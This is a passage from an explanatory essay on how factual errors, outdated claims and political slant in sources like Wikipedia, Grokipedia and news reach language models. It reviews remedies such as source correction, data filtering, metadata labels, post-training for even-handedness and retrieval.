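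In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), Bill Adair, the journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, counts 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him and none in Wikipedia's 700-word one. He thought Grok had made up only seven of them. A second Grokipedia article merged his life with that of a baseball coach of the same name. Adair also praises Grokipedia for finding details in obscure parts of the web and adding context that Wikipedia lacks, and he criticises Wikipedia's article for dwelling on trivial events and leaving out all criticism of his work.

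In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) agree that many Grokipedia articles are thorough and well structured. They think an AI-assisted encyclopedia could cover more people and events than volunteers do, especially if people took part in running it. They object to how Grokipedia is run. It stopped changing on about 24 April 2026 without any announcement, and updates resumed only in late September. In the meantime, its article on SpaceX did not mention the company's stock market launch in June. The public log also came to list many accepted corrections as rejected, even where the corrected text was still in the article. Wikipedia's articles can be just as wrong, but anyone can see who changed them and argue about the changes.

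### Citing Grokipedia and training on it

Other companies' chatbots cite Grokipedia. DiResta and Robertson report that a March 2026 analysis by the marketing firm Ahrefs found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers. ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode cited it most. Wikipedia had about 25 million citations, about 70 times as many. The citations show that these systems retrieved Grokipedia's pages, but not that anyone trained a model on them.

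There seems to be no public evidence that another developer has trained on Grokipedia, but developers' summaries of their data are too vague to rule it out. A developer could easily do so by accident. Triedman and Mantzarlis put a nearly complete copy on Hugging Face, where many developers look for data, and a filter that favours encyclopedic prose would probably give its articles high scores. Training data that included both encyclopedias would contain many of Wikipedia's facts and errors twice, the second time in Grok's words. Wikipedia's editors have ruled out Grokipedia as a source in nearly all cases, which blocks the most direct way for its claims to enter Wikipedia.

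### Model collapse

Repeated training on model output can also remove information. Suppose one page in 1,000 mentions the Mejia power station, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 new pages. The chance that none of them mentions the station is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A second model trained only on those pages could not learn that the station exists, and neither could any model trained on the second model's output. Common subjects are much less likely to be lost this way than rare ones.

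Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect, known as model collapse, in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on text the first one generated, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. In this version of the experiment, each generation's output replaced all the earlier text. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in every generation, the models got only slightly worse.

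Another 2024 paper, by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, explains why keeping the old text helps. In a simple statistical model, they compared replacing the data in each round with adding new output to everything collected so far. If the error after one round is e, then after n rounds it is

replacing: n × e

adding: at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × e

The second sum never exceeds about 1.64, however many rounds there are, because each new batch is a smaller part of the whole. The same pattern appeared in small language models trained on children's stories.

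In real training, AI-written text mostly adds to human writing instead of replacing it. Old Common Crawl snapshots still exist, and developers who deliberately train on synthetic text filter it and mix it with human writing. A collapse like the one reported in *Nature* is therefore unlikely. But old archives don't cover new events. If a local newspaper's AI-written report is the only account of a council election in 2026, developers will have no human-written account to include.

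## What reduces the errors and biases that models take from these sources?

Having a model look facts up when it answers is the best remedy for outdated facts, and correcting an article probably helps most when few other pages cover its subject. By their own measures, AI companies have reduced political bias in their models' answers, but those measures don't cover factual accuracy. Filtering the training text can keep a model from learning about a subject, but probably not from leaning left or right. None of these remedies provides articles on subjects that lack them.

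### Correcting the source

If Wikipedia's editors find an error, they can fix it before the next model trains on it. Semnani and colleagues intended CLAIRE, their system for finding contradictions, partly as a tool for editors. In their user study, experienced editors found 64.7% more contradictions in the same amount of time when they used CLAIRE.

Only about half of CLAIRE's flags in the random sample were real contradictions, and if it raised flags at the same rate across English Wikipedia, there would be roughly 150 million to check. Ten thousand volunteers, each checking ten flags a day, would still need about four years. They would also have to work out which of the two passages was wrong. It would make sense to start with subjects that few other websites describe.

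A correction to an article can reach a new model fairly quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives their knowledge cutoff (roughly, where the training data ends) as June 2026. A correction made in early June could therefore have influenced a model about three months later, but one made in July could only influence a later model.

That is the best case, because old copies can outweigh a new one, as they did for the RedPajama model. Developers could remove some of the old copies by keeping only the newest version of each web page and taking Wikipedia from a fresh download. Neither step is expensive, but copies on other websites would remain, and so would the many newspaper errors that nobody corrected.

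### Removing text before training

The best evidence of what filtering can do comes from work on biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to train models that lacked knowledge related to these weapons. They compiled a list of technical terms and flagged every document that contained at least two. A small classifier could then pick out the flagged documents that were really about the subject. For the main pretraining data, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the total.

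Researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter that removed text on an unwanted subject. The filtered models scored much lower on that subject and no worse on general tests. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore, even with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

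A developer could use the same method to remove a known hoax, such as the invented Aboriginal god Jar'Edo Wens, by deleting every page that names him. But the method selects text by subject rather than accuracy, so it can't recognise a wrong birth year unless someone supplies the right one, and then it would be better to correct the page than to delete it. Word lists also remove harmless text. In the mid-training data, the list alone removed 9.36% of documents. Adding the classifier cleared nearly half of these, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%.

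Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, suggest reducing political bias by filtering out heavily politicised text before training. They have not tested this, and the study they cite in support, by O'Brien and colleagues, gives a reason to doubt it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that a model can get only from a small number of documents, but they don't expect it to work for general tendencies, such as toxicity or adherence to a set of principles. In other experiments they discuss, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers. A political leaning seems more like a general tendency than a piece of knowledge.

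Removing political articles would also remove the facts in them. A *Guardian* article that attacks a pension reform may also report when parliament passed it, who voted for it and what it will cost. *The Guardian* and *HuffPost* were the main news sources of left-leaning text in both Olmo 2 corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined. A model trained without such articles would know less about politics and depend more on web searches, which would find the same articles. O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtered models can still use the missing information when the prompt supplies it.

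### Who decides what balance is?

A developer could keep political text but change its proportions. Ceron and colleagues found 12,790 left-leaning and 4,644 right-leaning documents in their sample of Olmo 2's main corpus. To make the numbers equal by deletion, a developer would have to remove

1 − 4,644 / 12,790 = 0.64

or 64% of the left-leaning documents. The researchers also estimated the balance from the news outlets that had published the documents, with a correction for the large number of left-leaning outlets on their list. By that measure, left-leaning outlets had a share of 59.3%, and equal numbers would require removing only 31% of their documents. The two measures cover different sets of documents, and a developer could defend either.

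Repeating the right-leaning documents would avoid deleting any reporting, but it could teach a model more errors. In the mid-training corpus, right-leaning text came almost entirely from blogs and similar sites. The most prominent included Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research, which argues that the Earth is only thousands of years old. Training on these pages three times might balance left and right, but it would make the model less accurate about geology.

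A developer could balance a corpus by including equal numbers of texts from each political party, by matching the parties' shares of the vote, or by following Wikipedia's neutrality rule. A corpus balanced between America's two main parties might seem politically skewed to Norwegians.

People also disagree about what individual documents support. Ceron and colleagues had two master's students judge 200 documents and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.59 overall, 0.81 on limiting migration and only 0.39 on free-market policies. A company that rebalances its corpus has to settle such disagreements for all its users, and most of them won't know it has done so.

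### Labelling text with its source

Labels can give a model more information about a text without removing any of it. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put a web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document. The model used the label to predict the document but did not have to predict the label itself:

loss = −ln p(next token | source label, preceding text)

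The last 10% of training used no labels, so that the model would learn to work without them. This was necessary because a model trained with labels to the end averaged only 50.3 on ten tests without labels, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model.

With the step included, a model of 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. They also helped models of other sizes, up to 8 billion parameters, and models trained on other web corpora. Adding labels takes almost no extra work because crawlers already record web addresses. The researchers ran each experiment only once, and a gain of one point is small, but models trained with the labels consistently did better.

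Labelling a prompt with a website's domain could also change how the trained model behaved. Wikipedia's domain made its output less toxic. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the domain of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain with a random string, the average score was still 56.7. The names evidently didn't matter for that gain, as long as pages from the same site shared a label, so the gain doesn't show that the model learned which websites are reliable. Short descriptions of each document's topic worked almost as well. The researchers don't know whether the model learned to give useful groups of documents more weight or whether the labels just helped it organise the training text.

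An earlier experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, in the 2024 part of *Physics of Language Models*, suggests that labels can make a model concentrate on certain text. They trained small models on invented biographies. One eighth of the tokens described people who each appeared 100 times, and the rest described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, who appeared too rarely for the models to learn about them. This junk reduced the amount that models stored about the first group by a factor of up to 20. When a special marker preceded each useful biography, the reduction was only a factor of 2, even though the models weren't told what the marker meant. With 300 exposures instead of 100, the marker removed the loss entirely.

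Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to adding "wikipedia.org" to every paragraph of Wikipedia, and conclude that models can identify domains rich in high-quality knowledge by themselves. However, the useful biographies in their experiment were repeated more often than the junk but were no truer, so a Wikipedia label could help a model learn Wikipedia's mistakes as well as its facts.

A more relevant test would be to train a model on conflicting claims from labelled sources and see which claims it repeats. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a similar test, using random labels to mark reliable and unreliable statements, and found a small effect.

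Later studies disagree about which labels are worth adding. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports the most favourable result. With web addresses as labels, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, while quality scores and topics made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that quality scores help if they are detailed enough, but that combining them with addresses produced a finished model about as good as one without labels.

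Labels could also carry dates, which might help a model recognise that an article naming last year's prime minister is old. Gao and colleagues mention a 2022 experiment in which Dhingra and colleagues trained models with timestamps. The Gao study did not cover post-training, so it is unclear how much of the labels' effect would remain in a chatbot.

### Training a model to be even-handed

After a model has learned from the corpus, companies can also change how it discusses politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes rewarding the model in post-training for answers that fit certain traits, such as discussing politics so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative. In its app, the company also starts each conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions to Claude that covers how to discuss politics.

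To measure the result, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request in a pair might ask for an essay in favour of a Democratic policy and the other for an essay in favour of a Republican one. Another model then judged whether the two replies were equally detailed, helpful and well supported. These are the shares of pairs that passed:

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
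| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The comparison was not entirely fair. Claude had its system prompt, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none, and Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can appreciably affect the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged the replies. GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise, but two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the judges differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one sounded helpful but did not fulfill the request.

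OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a different test, with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model scores the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as its own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias, especially those with a liberal slant.

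OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users show any sign of political bias, but most of ChatGPT's answers have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 100 were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

Both tests measure tone and also detect some unequal coverage, since a model does badly on either if it gives one side three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points. Neither scores factual accuracy, so two essays that are equally persuasive and detailed could do well even if both are wrong. Anthropic's test might penalise a model for citing stronger evidence on one side when stronger evidence exists. Both tests concentrate on American politics, and OpenAI's leaves out answers that use web search. Neither would have detected the gap between Chinese and English answers about China.

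The companies' idea of neutrality is open to political dispute. Fortune (2025) notes that Anthropic published its results as the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* objects to a trait about respecting "traditional values and institutions", which it sees as an accommodation to current political demands. The full trait puts those values alongside "more progressive viewpoints", and Anthropic says it has trained models on such traits since early 2024, before Trump returned to office, though the company chose the traits itself.

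The 2025 scores are for much older models. Anthropic has continued to test for political bias, and its *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has sections on even-handedness and election integrity. Even a perfect score would not show which facts a model had learned about each side. Ceron and colleagues also cite two studies in which researchers had only limited success in changing models' political leanings through post-training.

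### Looking facts up

Retrieval lets a chatbot use a corrected article without waiting for a new model. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, models answered far better when the prompt contained the fact they needed. Answering questions about real news is harder, because a chatbot has to find the right page, understand it and cite it.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, October 2025) reports a test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers to questions about the news and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Problems with sources, such as missing or misleading citations, affected 31% of answers, and major inaccuracies affected 20%. Some assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him, an error that a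 search would have corrected.

The 20% figure is therefore closer to an error rate than the 45% figure. The judges worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, which may have made the judges strict. The answers date from mid-2025, and the models have improved since.

A newer test by NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard had better results. They put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a famous monastery in Kyiv. Russia, not Ukraine, had shelled it, and Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots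 beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that every chatbot caught the false premise.

These results are compatible with the broadcasters' findings, since recognising a well-publicised falsehood is easier than getting every detail of a news story right. Publishing a correction doesn't always help. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Several models repeated misinformation both before and after Full Fact had written about it.

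A chatbot that searches the web draws on many of the same sources it was trained on, including Wikipedia. Retrieval can replace the 2019 version of an article with today's, but if today's version is wrong or one-sided, the answer probably will be too. The reader at least gets a link to check the answer against.

Better judgement about sources would help, but it is hard to add with a simple instruction. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, was told to rate the trustworthiness of the documents it had found before rewriting its answers. Its score on a test of truthfulness barely rose, from 85.03 to 85.19.

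One reason may be that a model can misjudge an outlet's reliability, or judge it correctly but fail to use that judgement. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes Learn2Discern, a test by Ashkinaze and colleagues that pairs altered answers with real news outlets of known reliability and distinguishes between these two failures. A table of reliability ratings would help only with misjudgement. Even then, one rating per outlet is crude, because a newspaper can be excellent on local politics and poor on medicine.

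Retrieval may also weaken the sources it depends on. Wührl and colleagues point out that a user who gets a satisfactory answer may not visit the original page, and they cite reports that human traffic to such pages has fallen. Wikipedia recruits its editors from its readers, and newspapers need readers for subscriptions and advertising. If both lose enough readers, chatbots will have fewer new articles to retrieve.

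### What disclosure would allow

If developers published details of their training data, outsiders could find out which remedies work, although this alone wouldn't correct any answers. Without releasing its corpus, a developer could state how much text it took from each major source, when it copied that text and how many times it trained on it. It could also let researchers search the corpus for a phrase, as some developers of open models already do. Someone who found a chatbot describing Jar'Edo Wens could then check whether the hoax was in its training data.

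Researchers could start one useful test without waiting for developers to disclose their training data. Wikipedia records the date of each edit, so they could collect several hundred old errors with the dates of their corrections, along with similar errors that are still in the encyclopedia. They could then ask successive models about all of them, with search switched off. If newer models stopped repeating the corrected errors but kept repeating the others, this would be good evidence that correcting Wikipedia reduces errors in models, and would show how long that takes. The researchers should then correct the remaining errors in Wikipedia. Details of the training data would help explain why a model still repeated a corrected error, for example by showing whether its developer had used an old crawl.

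Companies have reason to keep their training data secret, because competitors could copy a successful mix and publishers could use the details in court. Giving access only to selected researchers would reduce both risks, but everyone else would have to trust the researchers' reports.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

| Remedy | False statements | Outdated statements | Slanted wording | Missing content |
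|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the source | Helps, but old copies remain | Helps from the next model onwards | Helps where editors can agree | Helps only if people write new articles |
| Filtering or rebalancing | Can remove known hoaxes | Can remove old versions of pages | Untested, and may remove facts | Usually makes it worse |
| Source labels | May strengthen a favoured source's errors | Date labels might help | Little evidence | No direct help |
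| Post-training | Can teach a model to decline when unsure | Can teach it to search | Reduces bias on the companies' tests | Can teach it to admit ignorance |
| Retrieval | Helps if a better page exists | Helps most | Depends on the pages it finds | Helps if someone has published the information |

A developer could combine several fixes at low cost by training on recent copies of Wikipedia and news articles, labelling them with their source and date, and having the chatbot search for anything likely to have changed. Filling gaps in coverage costs more, because people have to write the missing content or digitise what exists only on paper.
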